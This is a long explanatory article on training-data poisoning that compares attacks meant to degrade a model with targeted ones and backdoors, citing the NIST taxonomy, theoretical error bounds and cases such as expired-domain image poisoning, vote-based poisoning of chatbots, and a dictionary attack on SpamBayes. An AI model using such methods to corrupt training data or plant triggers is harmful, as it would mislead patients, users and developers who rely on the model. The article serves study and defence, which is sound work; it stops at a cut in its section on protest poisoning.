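# Degrading a Model or Steering It: Two Goals of Training-Data Poisoning

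## What training-data poisoning is and what the attacker may want

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to make the trained model behave badly. Other attacks target a finished model by altering its input, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign, and leave the model unchanged. Poisoning puts the fault in the model's parameters, so every copy of the model has it too. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, when researchers targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

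People who poison training data may want a model that nobody can rely on, or one that works well except on certain inputs, where it gives the answer they want. Researchers disagree about which goal is the more serious threat, and even about whether the two are distinct.

### How a model learns from examples

In supervised learning, developers give a training program many examples, each pairing an input with a label, the correct answer for that input. For a skin-lesion classifier, the input is a photograph of a mole and the label is "benign" or "malignant". The program adjusts the model's numerical parameters to reduce the loss, a score of how far the model's answers are from the labels. The model gets its rule for recognising melanoma from the examples, not from a programmer. The developers keep some examples out of training as a test set and count how many of those the finished model gets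 right. If the count satisfies them, they assume the model will do about as well on new patients and deploy it.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* describes one such classifier. Its developers trained, validated and tested it on a public image collection called HAM10000, using only images of melanomas and ordinary moles whose diagnosis a biopsy had confirmed. A biopsy is about as good a source of labels as medicine offers, but it doesn't protect the file where the result is later stored from tampering.

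### How attackers reach the data

Ideally, developers would collect and label all their training data themselves in a controlled setting. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that many lack the time and money to do this, so they use data that other people have handled. The clearest example is crowd labelling, where a company pays strangers on a platform such as Mechanical Turk to label data, and a dishonest worker can deliberately mislabel it. Each worker normally labels only a small part of the data, which limits the damage but does not rule it out.

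An attacker can poison data scraped from the web without being an insider. Many of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user of the list downloads the pictures afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy one and serve a different picture from the old address. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten collections they examined. Wikipedia was vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots of its text at predictable times. Its volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a snapshot survives in the copy that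 developers download. These results are from 2022 and 2023, and the maintainers of six of the ten collections have since adopted checks that reveal a swapped picture. However, joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with American, British and New Zealand agencies still warns about both methods.

A newer route is user feedback, since companies that run chatbots often retrain them on users' votes on answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The attacker got the model to sometimes produce a false statement, then voted for it. After retraining on a few hundred such interactions mixed with honest feedback, the model repeated invented facts in contexts unlike those of the attack, with no noticeable loss on standard benchmarks. The experiments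 used models of about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Hospitals have reason to share data because pooled records cover more kinds of patient, and a model that learns from them should diagnose more accurately. Where privacy rules stop hospitals from handing records over, they can use federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a shared model. This keeps the records private, but as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, it does nothing to ensure that the contributed data are sound. One compromised hospital can spoil a model that all the others use. Many people inside a single hospital could poison the data. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) name radiology technicians, pathology staff, record-keeping staff,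 data analysts and research coordinators, who all handle training data in their normal work and would not need access to the model's code. They present their attack scenarios as hypothetical and report no actual incident at a hospital.

The documented incidents come mostly from systems that keep retraining on live data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes three. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to retrain its spam filter so that their other malicious mail would get through. And someone submitted many near-copies of a piece of ransomware to a virus-sharing platform, which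 led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family of ransomware. In the Gmail and VirusTotal cases, the attackers wanted to get particular items through rather than make the filter fail at everything.

### What the attacker can change

An attacker with access to the training data may be able to alter only part of each example. Label flipping changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone, so a photograph labelled "malignant" might be relabelled "benign". In the simplest version, the attacker picks examples at random. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) describes this as flipping the labels of a fixed fraction of the training set. This method requires no knowledge of the model. Flipping the most influential labels does more harm for the same number of changes, but finding the best set is computationally intractable, so attackers rely on approximations. They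 also generally need to know something about the model and how its developers train it.

Other attackers change the inputs, change both inputs and labels, or add made-up examples. Clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker cannot set the labels, is especially awkward for defenders. Developers may have experts check every label, or may get labels from an outside source, as makers of malware detectors do when they use antivirus programs to label files that strangers submit. The attacker must then use examples whose labels look right. One method alters an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model's internal representation of it moves close to that of a target image. For example, an attacker could alter a photo of a benign mole so that its representation is close to that of a particular melanoma. A dermatologist would correctly label the mole benign, and a model trained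 on it would learn to classify the melanoma as benign too.

An attacker's goal is separate from how much the attacker can change and in how many examples. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, makes this distinction in the usual way, with one axis running from untargeted to targeted attacks and the other from label flipping to clean-label poisoning.

### Two goals under one budget

An old attack on spam filters shows how the same trick can serve either goal. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could send spam stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns that ordinary words are a sign of spam, starts throwing away legitimate mail of every sort, and its owner may well switch it off. Now suppose the attacker stuffs the spam with just one thing, the name of a rival company. Cinà and colleagues open their article with this version. The filter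 goes on working for everybody, except that the rival's promotions end up in the spam folder. (In both versions the poisoned messages really are spam, so their labels are correct.)

The two goals can be stated exactly. Write $D$ for the clean training set and $D'$ for the poisoned one. The poisoning budget $\eta$ is the fraction of training examples that the attacker can change, so $D'$ may differ from $D$ in at most that fraction. Let $\theta(D')$ be the model that training produces from the poisoned data, and let $\ell$ be its loss on a case with input $x$ and true answer $y$. Degradation, the goal of making the model unreliable in general, is then the problem

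$$\max_{D'} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,\ell(\theta(D');x,y)\,\big]$$

where $P$ is the whole population of cases that the model will meet. In words: of all the changes the budget allows, find those that make the average loss over all test inputs as high as possible.

Targeted manipulation is the goal of controlling the model's output on chosen inputs while the rest stays normal. Let $T$ be the chosen inputs, $y^{*}$ the answer the attacker wants for them, and $f_{\theta(D')}(x)$ the answer the poisoned model gives. With the same budget, the attacker now solves

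$$\max_{D'} \; \Pr_{x\sim T}\big[\,f_{\theta(D')}(x)=y^{*}\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,\ell(\theta(D');x,y)\,\big]\le L_0+\tau$$

where $L_0$ is the average loss of a model trained on clean data and $\tau$ is a small allowance. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, give a version without the constraint: the attacker minimises the sum of two losses, one on ordinary cases and one on the target cases. Either way, average loss turns up in both problems and the attackers pull it in opposite directions. Someone who wants degradation drives it up. Someone who wants control over particular outputs has to hold it down, since a model that has visibly got worse may never go into use.

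Both problems are hard because the effect of the attacker's data depends on how training uses them. Properly testing a candidate change therefore means retraining the model. For large neural networks this soon takes too much computation, and much of the technical literature consists of ways to avoid that computation.

The numbers in this skin-lesion example are invented. A group of hospitals trains the classifier on 10,000 images. When trained on clean data, it gets 900 of 1,000 test lesions right. The attacker can flip up to 200 of the training labels, or 2%.

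An attacker who wants to degrade the model spreads the 200 flips across moles and melanomas of every kind, which shifts the model's boundary between benign and malignant in many places. The model might now get 870 right, though how far accuracy would really fall is an empirical and contested question. The 30 additional errors look random. Some patients have a harmless mole cut out and some go home with a cancer, and doctors can't tell from any feature of the lesion which answers to distrust.

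Suppose instead that the attacker wants the model to classify melanomas with little pigment as benign. These make up 3% of the images, and the attacker relabels 200 of the roughly 300 in the training set as "benign". Of the 30 in the test set, the clean model catches 24 and the poisoned model catches 4. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, and all 20 new errors are missed melanomas of this type. If the model's behaviour on other cases stays the same, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than the targeted group's share of the cases. That limit is three percentage points for this group and close to zero if the attacker targets a single patient's photograph.

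The set $T$ can be very small or fairly large. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker who can only flip labels and who cares about one test case. Poisoning that makes a model fail on one group of inputs, like the pale melanomas, is a subpopulation attack. A backdoor is also a form of targeted manipulation. The wrong output appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, so $T$ consists of inputs to which someone has added the trigger. For example, the attacker might put a dot of blue ink in the corner of 200 training images and label all of them "benign". The finished model classifies lesions normally unless the picture has a blue dot, in which case it classifies the lesion as "benign" whatever it looks like. This gives the attacker the most precise control, but somebody also has to get the dot into the later picture.

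### What NIST and others call the two goals

The March 2025 edition of the NIST classification is still current, according to the institute's page for Vassilev and colleagues. For models that predict or classify, it sorts attacks by the security violation the attacker wants, which can be an "availability breakdown", an "integrity violation" or a "privacy compromise". Poisoning can cause either of the first two. Availability poisoning degrades the model indiscriminately on all samples. Targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning are both integrity violations, because they change the model's answers on a small set of samples to suit the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues discuss subpopulation attacks under targeted poisoning. They list clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity, because the term describes a limit on what the attacker can do and is compatible with either goal.

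The terms "availability" and "integrity" come from computer security and fit poisoning a little awkwardly. A degraded classifier is still available in the everyday sense because it answers every query, but it answers so badly that the service is no longer worth having. Other authors use different terms, and the table matches them up.

| Plain term | Term in Vassilev and colleagues | Other names in use |
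|---|---|---|
| Degradation | Availability poisoning | Indiscriminate, untargeted or sample-generic poisoning |
| Targeted manipulation | Integrity violation through poisoning | Integrity poisoning |
| Targeted manipulation of a few chosen inputs | Targeted poisoning | Sample-specific poisoning |
| Targeted manipulation of one group of inputs | Subpopulation poisoning | Subpopulation attack |
| Targeted manipulation by means of a trigger | Backdoor poisoning | Trojan attack |

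The match is imperfect. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a recent survey, classifies all data poisoning as an integrity attack and reserves "availability" for attacks that make a service unusable or unreliable. Its use of "integrity attack" therefore doesn't imply that the attacker targeted particular inputs. Some authors also classify attacks by the kind of error the attacker wants. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes error-generic attacks, which seek any error, from error-specific ones, which seek a particular kind, such as predictions that are too high. An attack can affect nearly every input and still aim at one kind of error, so it doesn't fit neatly into a two-way division. An older classification by Barreno and colleagues already treated the breadth of an attack and the type of violation as separate questions.

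### Where the disagreement lies

Many researchers consider targeted manipulation the greater danger, partly because ordinary performance measures usually expose general degradation. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also argues that targeted manipulation can succeed with a few well-chosen samples, while degradation typically needs broader access to the data. Others consider degradation a serious goal in its own right, since a saboteur may want a system that nobody can trust. Abtahi and colleagues include the sabotage of a hospital's AI among the motives they consider. A third view is that the two goals cannot be cleanly separated, because the same poisoned labels can lower overall accuracy and do most of their harm to one group.

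These views differ on four questions. How much does a small share of wrong labels reduce accuracy? Why might a modest loss of accuracy do great harm in medicine and other high-stakes uses? Would anyone notice the damage before it reached patients or customers? And do large language models, which learn from far more text than anyone can check, change the comparison?

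## The view that targeted manipulation is the greater danger

People who hold this view usually start with what the attacker gains. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, imagine a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get one application approved, and a marketing campaign meant to make a language model associate one product with good experiences. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, describe a business or political group that plants fake likes and comments on a social network so that its posts reach particular users. These attackers would gain nothing from a model that fails at random, because each wants a specific result.

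People who hold this view also expect ordinary tests to miss a targeted attack, since one wrongly approved loan hardly changes a model's accuracy. NIST says degradation can usually be detected with standard measures, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

Targeted manipulation also tends to be easy. An attacker who controls the labels can insert several examples with the wrong label they want the target to receive, and the model will learn it. According to NIST, this is effective enough that researchers mostly study the harder clean-label version. To make a model fail on a whole group, the attacker needs very little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned examples proportional to the group's size. Researchers have even planted backdoors by changing labels alone. By contrast, degrading a model by flipping labels may require poisoning a large percentage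 of the training data, and attempts to degrade neural networks have often had weak results. One exception is the 2008 work on spam by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, who made a filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages and could also make the same filter block specific emails.

### One group out of fifty

A hypothetical lender shows why an attacker gains by concentrating the poisoning budget in one place. The lender has 10,000 past records in 50 groups of 200, and all the records in a group have the same label, either repaid or not repaid. For each new applicant, the model predicts the most common label in the applicant's group, and on clean data it is always right.

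An attacker flips 101 labels, just over 1% of the total. If all 101 are in one group, wrong labels outnumber right ones there by 101 to 99, and the model misclassifies every future member of that group. If the attacker spreads the flips evenly, each group has only two or three wrong labels out of 200, and the model's predictions stay the same.

The reversed group makes up 2% of applicants, so average accuracy falls from 100% to 98%. No attack of this size can lower it further. But the attacker could have reversed any of the 50 groups with the same number of flips, so every applicant is vulnerable to an attacker who knows their group. Reversing all 50 groups would take 5,050 flips, more than half of the data.

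An attacker who only wanted to lower accuracy would also do best to put all 101 flips in one group, and accuracy would fall by the same 2 points. That is little damage for a saboteur, but an attacker who cares about that particular group has fully achieved their goal.

### How the risk grows with the budget

Learning theorists have studied both of the error rates in this example. In the notation introduced earlier, where $D'$ is any training set that the budget $\eta$ allows, the two rates are

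$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{D'}\;\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,f_{\theta(D')}(x)\neq y\,\big]$$

$$\text{targeted:}\quad \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,f_{\theta(D')}(x)\neq y \ \text{ for at least one } D'\,\big]$$

An untargeted attacker picks one poisoned training set for every input, while a targeted attacker sees the input first and picks a set to suit it. For the lender's model, the untargeted rate is 2% and the targeted rate is 100%. The targeted rate is the share of inputs that an attacker could make fail one at a time. These inputs would not all fail in the same model, so a targeted rate of 100% does not mean that the model will get everything wrong.

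Kearns and Li proved the basic result on untargeted poisoning in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1988). On almost any learning task, an attacker who corrupts a fraction $\eta$ of the examples can force an error rate of at least $\eta/(1-\eta)$, however much data and computing time the learner has. The attacker does this by leaving the learner with two rules it cannot tell apart. Suppose the rules disagree only on one kind of case, which makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population. Honest examples of that kind arrive at the rate $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, and the attacker can supply false ones at the rate $\eta$. When the two rates are equal, the data look the same whichever rule is correct, and the learner can only guess. Solving $(1-\eta)\varepsilon=\eta$ gives $\varepsilon=\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is 1.01% when $\eta$ is 1% and about 11% when $\eta$ is 10%. Kearns and Li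 conclude that 90% accuracy requires less than about 10% bad data.

A learner with unlimited computing time can also keep the damage close to that level. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates the known result that such a learner can search every rule of the given type, choose the one that agrees with the most training labels, and end up with an error of order $\eta$. This works even if the attacker sees the whole training set before choosing which examples to corrupt, but the search is usually far too slow to carry out. Blanc and colleagues also constructed artificial tasks on which fast algorithms do well when the examples the attacker may corrupt are chosen at random. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no fast algorithm reaches 51% accuracy on these tasks when the attacker chooses the examples, even at a much lower rate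 of corruption. A real training method might therefore have a much larger error than a learner with unlimited time.

Against a targeted attacker, the damage also depends on how flexible the model is. Theorists measure flexibility by the VC dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of cases that a type of model can label in every possible combination. For example, a rule might call a mole malignant if it is wider than some cut-off. A single mole can get either label, depending on the cut-off. With two moles, no cut-off makes the narrower one malignant and the wider one benign, so the rule's VC dimension is 1. The lender's model can give each of its 50 groups either label independently, so its VC dimension is 50.

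Hanneke and colleagues showed that if some rule of the given type gets every case right, the best achievable error under targeted poisoning is of order $d\eta$. The factor $d$ appears because the attacker can wait to see which group the target belongs to and then use the whole budget there. Suppose the lender's groups are unequal, with only 19 records in each of 49 groups and the other 9,069 in the last. A much smaller budget of ten flips, or 0.1% of the data, is now enough to reverse any one of the small groups. About 9.3% of applicants are vulnerable, which is close to $2d\eta$, but reversing one group lowers average accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

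Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner can always keep the error to this order by splitting the training data into about seven times as many pieces as there are examples the attacker can corrupt. They train a separate model on each piece and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each corrupted example can affect only one model, so at least six in seven of the models are trained on uncorrupted data.

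Most real data don't allow a perfect rule, since two borrowers with identical records may behave differently. Researchers therefore measure excess error, which is the error above the lowest that the type of model could reach on clean data. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable excess error under targeted poisoning is about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, which is much larger than $d\eta$ for small budgets.

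The argument starts with a single group whose labels behave like tosses of a biased coin. The learner has to guess the next toss from many past ones, and the attacker already knows what it will be. The learner should nearly always guess tails if heads comes up 40% of the time, and heads if it comes up 60% of the time. With a budget of 1%, the attacker can shift the apparent rate of heads by one percentage point in either direction, which gives a window two points wide. Ten such windows cover the range from 40% to 60%, so in at least one of them the learner's chance of guessing heads must rise by roughly 0.1. If the coin's true bias is in that window, the attacker can make heads look less common when the next toss is heads and more common when it is tails, adding several percentage points of error with a budget of 1%. The added error scales with the square root of the budget, and $\sqrt{0.01}$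 is 0.1. With $d$ groups, the attacker uses the whole budget on the target's group, where it amounts to a share $d\eta$ of the examples, and the excess error becomes about $\sqrt{d\eta}$.

To do this well, the learner has to use randomness. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attacker with even a small budget can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% on some tasks of this kind. In the coin problem, a deterministic learner switches from tails to heads at some fixed count, so if the coin is nearly fair, the attacker only has to move the count past that point. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by having the learner take the majority of a small random sample of the tosses. With a budget of 1%, the sample has about 100 tosses, of which about one is corrupt. The margin between heads and tails is typically around ten, so the corrupt toss rarely changes the majority.

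The table puts numbers into the three formulas, leaving out constant factors.

| VC dimension $d$ | Budget $\eta$ | Untargeted error, $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | Targeted error if a perfect rule exists, $d\eta$ | Targeted excess error otherwise, $\sqrt{d\eta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 22% |

The targeted columns show only orders of magnitude. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that an attacker can force an excess error of $\sqrt{d\eta}/36$, which is about 0.3% in the middle row. Their upper limit is above 100% in every row, so it rules nothing out. Hanneke and colleagues also leave a wide gap between their limits, and the error they prove an attacker can force never exceeds 1%. The theorems are more informative about how the risk changes. If developers cut the attacker's budget to a hundredth, untargeted error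 also falls to about a hundredth, but targeted error falls only to a tenth because it scales with the square root of the budget. Chornomaz and colleagues also found tasks on which collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same, because the excess error keeps returning to the square-root level however large the training set grows.

These results support the view that small budgets favour the targeted attacker. But they are worst-case results about tasks that the theorists designed to be hard, and real data may be less vulnerable. For large neural networks, the VC dimension is so high that $d\eta$ exceeds 1 at almost any budget, and the formulas no longer give useful numbers. Experiments are needed to show whether attackers can do this to a neural network.

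### The campaigns against Gmail and VirusTotal

Spammers provide the best evidence that real attackers have specific aims. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), writing from Google, says that the most advanced spam groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam". A user's report serves as a label, so this is label flipping by ordinary account holders. NIST dates the campaigns against Gmail to about 2016, but Bursztein's first-hand account describes at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

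Bursztein calls this "model skewing" and says it was the most common kind of poisoning that Google observed. In the other kind, people abused feedback systems to get legitimate content penalised, such as a competitor's. Both kinds have a particular beneficiary or victim, as one would expect if the targeted view were right. But Bursztein doesn't say that the spammers succeeded, and Google clearly detected their attempts. The spammers also wanted all of their mail to get through, which is a much broader target than a single loan application.

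The VirusTotal case is less clear. According to its entry in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family, all with the same compile time. Someone had used a tool that rewrites program code to turn one file into many variants. Some of the variants wouldn't run, but security products still classified them as the same ransomware. The attack clearly concerned one family of malware, but its purpose has to be inferred, because the entry lists no culprit or motive and the visible errors were false alarms about broken files. The uploader may have hoped to blur the definition of the family until the working version escaped detection, but there's no evidence that this happened.

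These cases support the claim about motive better than the claims that targeted attacks are hard to notice and take few resources. Both attacks involved large numbers of submissions, and defenders noticed both. But a small attack that worked and that nobody noticed would not be in the public record.

### Some targets are much harder than others

Researchers who test targeted attacks usually report an average success rate over randomly chosen targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) argues that these averages are misleading. Its main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The attacker could alter 500 of the training images (1%), but not their labels, and the changes had to be too small for a person to notice. The attacker knew the training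 data, the model's architecture and the training procedure. An attack succeeded only if the trained model assigned the target image to the wrong class the attacker had chosen.

Xu and colleagues first took 100 test images of planes and tried to make a model misclassify each one as each of the nine other classes, with eight attempts per pair of image and target class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the pairs and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%.

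They then looked for a way to predict which images would be hard to poison. They trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly over the course of training. They expected images that were classified correctly almost from the start to be hard to poison, and images whose classification kept changing to be easy. In each class they attacked the 50 most and the 50 least reliably classified images, for a total of 72,000 attacks. Among the planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the reliably classified images and 93.83% of the time on the unreliably classified ones.

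Some of the easy successes may have little to do with poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class, the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues left these out when they compared wrong classes with one another, since they would count as successes without any attack. One of their easy targets is a car that the clean models had recognised less than 3% of the time during training, so making a model misclassify it shows little about the attack. But easy and hard targets still differed in another experiment, in which they adapted a pretrained model and attacked only images that every clean model got right at the end of training. The stronger of two attacks succeeded on 95% of the easy images and 50% of the hard ones, and the weaker attack succeeded on 28% and 1%.

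Raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% of the training set increased the success rate on ten hard images only from 64% to 73%. On ten easy images, the rate was already 70% with a budget of 0.1%, or 50 training images. Success also depended on the network. With a different architecture, the same attack succeeded on the hard images only 9% of the time for one wrong class and 22% for another.

How much this weakens the case for targeted manipulation depends on who chooses the target. A loan applicant can target only their own application, which may be a hard one, so an average success rate of 79% is a poor guide to their chances. An attacker who wants to fool the model about any one of a thousand images can pick an easy one. Xu and colleagues recommend judging attacks by their success on the hardest targets, on the grounds that security is about the worst case. That is sensible for comparing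 attacks, but the worst case for a defender is the easiest target, and the same experiments show that attacks on easy targets succeed with very small poisoning budgets. Xu and colleagues accept this when they advise defenders to protect the most vulnerable cases first.

That advice requires a way to find the vulnerable cases, and their method doesn't always work. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the supposedly hard images were often easier to poison than the easy ones. With a budget of just 0.05%, the main attack succeeded on these "hard" images 66% of the time for one wrong class and 78% for another.

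The attacker in this set-up is stronger than a real one in some respects and weaker in others. Few outsiders know a developer's whole training set, and Xu and colleagues note that success rates fall sharply when the attacker has to work with a substitute model. Their attacker also replaces clean images instead of adding new ones, which makes the attack easier. But the attacker can't change labels, whereas a dishonest crowd worker or records clerk could mislabel examples that resemble the target.

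### The attacker has to know the target in advance

All of this work assumes that the attacker knows the target before training begins. In the theorems of Chornomaz and colleagues, the attacker sees the clean training set, the target case and its correct answer, then decides what to corrupt. A loan applicant could come close to this, since the application is their own, and so could someone with a piece of malware to protect. Other attackers can't know the exact input in advance. Hanneke and colleagues also mention an adversary who wants a self-driving car to speed up at a stop sign, but the picture the car's camera takes will depend on the light and the angle. If the target is a hospital patient, the photograph of their mole may not exist until long after the hospital has trained its model.

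An attacker in this position can aim at a broader target, such as all stop signs or all moles of one type, but this takes more poisoned examples and reduces overall accuracy more. A backdoor avoids the problem, but only if the attacker can get the trigger into the picture the model later classifies.

The poison also has to arrive before a round of training. The people who attacked Gmail and VirusTotal didn't have to worry about this, because both systems kept retraining. If a developer trains a model only once, the attacker has to choose the target before the model exists. Someone who only wants to make the model unreliable has the same deadline but doesn't have to choose a target.

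## The view that general degradation is a serious goal in its own right

An attacker who only wants to make a model unreliable can skip most of the planning that a targeted attack requires. The attacker does not need to choose a victim before training or have access to the model once it is in use, and any wrong answer serves the goal.

This makes degradation convenient, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want it. People who consider degradation a serious goal point out that some attackers profit when an owner abandons a model, and that others, such as protesters and hostile states, aren't seeking profit.

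### Getting a spam filter switched off

Spammers make money when people see their advertisements. If the owner of a spam filter turns it off, all the spam arrives without the spammer having to disguise any of it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how a spammer might get the owner to do this. The paper describes an attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

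SpamBayes learns from past emails that its owner has labelled as spam or legitimate. It gives each word $w$ a score between 0 and 1,

$$P(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word and $h(w)$ is the share of legitimate emails that do. A score near 1 means that the word is typical of spam. To judge a new email, the filter combines the scores of its most telling words, up to 150 of them, and classifies the email as spam, legitimate or "unsure".

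The dictionary attack takes the trick of stuffing spam with ordinary words to its limit by putting an entire dictionary in each email. An example with invented numbers shows why a few emails can be enough. Suppose the training set has 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and the word "quarterly" appears in 20 legitimate emails and 2 spam emails. Ignoring a small correction that SpamBayes makes for rare words, its spam score is 0.09. After 101 attack emails, the word appears in 103 of 5,101 spam emails and its score rises to 0.83. A common word such as "meeting", which appears in 1,000 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.16. The attack therefore works mainly through the less common words, many of which appear in ordinary correspondence.

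Nelson and colleagues tried two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early internet forum. Their test emails came from a public collection built around the energy company Enron's mail. With 10,000 training emails and 101 attack emails (1% of the training set), the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use. Half of the mail was legitimate and the filter's handling of spam hardly changed, so the attack caused errors on roughly 18% of all mail.

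The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the attack emails were very long. When the Usenet emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails combined. A check on message length would probably have caught them, although Nelson and colleagues say an attacker could adjust the emails to avoid it.

The filter's owner would have good reason to give up on it at this point. Most people rarely open their spam folder, so they may miss a legitimate email that lands there. Once a third of their legitimate mail is going astray, they have to search through the spam for it, which the filter was supposed to spare them. Labeling the emails "unsure" is nearly as bad, since somebody still has to read them. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter, though they didn't test this on actual users.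 Whether the owner searches the spam folder or turns the filter off, they see more spam, which is what the spammer wanted.

The study's second attack, the focused attack, targets particular emails. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a customer could send spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and used a training set of 5,000 emails. When the attacker sent 300 emails (6% of the training set) and guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. When the attacker sent 100 emails and guessed half of the words, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

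These figures don't fit the usual claim that targeted attacks need less poison. The dictionary attack used about 1% of the training mail and hit any given legitimate email 36% of the time, while the focused attack used 2% and hit its one target 32% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used training sets of different sizes. The focused emails were also far shorter and didn't affect the rest of the inbox, which would suit an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

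Nelson and colleagues showed that the general and targeted attacks come from the same calculation. Adding a word to an attack email raises that word's score without affecting the scores of other words. A higher word score can never make an email look less like spam, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word. An attacker who knows the exact target email can include only the words in it, and the attack works just as well. In this case, at least, attackers degrade the whole filter because they lack the information to target a particular email.

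The study also tested a defence that measures how much each new email worsens the filter's performance and rejects the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary email in a small trial but couldn't tell the focused emails from ordinary spam. In April 2008 a member of the SpamBayes mailing list suggested adopting it against the untargeted attack, and Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that training the filter by hand already did something similar.

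There is much less evidence that spammers have tried this. They do fill their messages with innocent words, but usually to get those same messages past the filter. The spammers who attacked Gmail wanted their own mail to get through, and a working filter that accepted it would have suited them better than no filter. Researchers had shown before 2008 that other protective systems had the same weakness. Nelson and colleagues describe Chung and Mok's attack on Autograph, a program that learned from network traffic how to block computer worms. The attacker first behaves suspiciously enough to get noticed, then sends traffic that resembles normal use, so Autograph writes rules that block legitimate users.

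### Setting back a rival or a military opponent

A company could gain if a competitor's model were a little worse than its own, no matter which questions the model got wrong. The competitor might also lose months looking for a fault in its code when the fault is in its data. However, the people Google caught trying to hurt competitors wanted particular content penalised, which is a targeted aim. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a company poisoning a rival's data to make its model worse in general.

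The closest example is a case of insider sabotage. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and denied reports that the damage exceeded $10 million. The intern interfered with the training process, not the data, so this wasn't data poisoning. But it shows that someone with access may want to spoil a model without wanting any particular output from it, and many insiders who could tamper with training software could also tamper with the data.

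A military opponent has an even simpler motive. If an army relies on a model to recognise vehicles, its enemy benefits from almost any confusion between tanks and trucks, and can't know in advance which vehicles will be where. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of this either, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since both a successful attacker and an army that discovered it had relied on a poisoned model would keep quiet.

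### Protest and Poison Fountain

Protesters have been much more open about their goals. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compares data poisoning to the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's arrest, and to hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. The hotel workers are the closer comparison to general degradation, because they didn't target particular guests.

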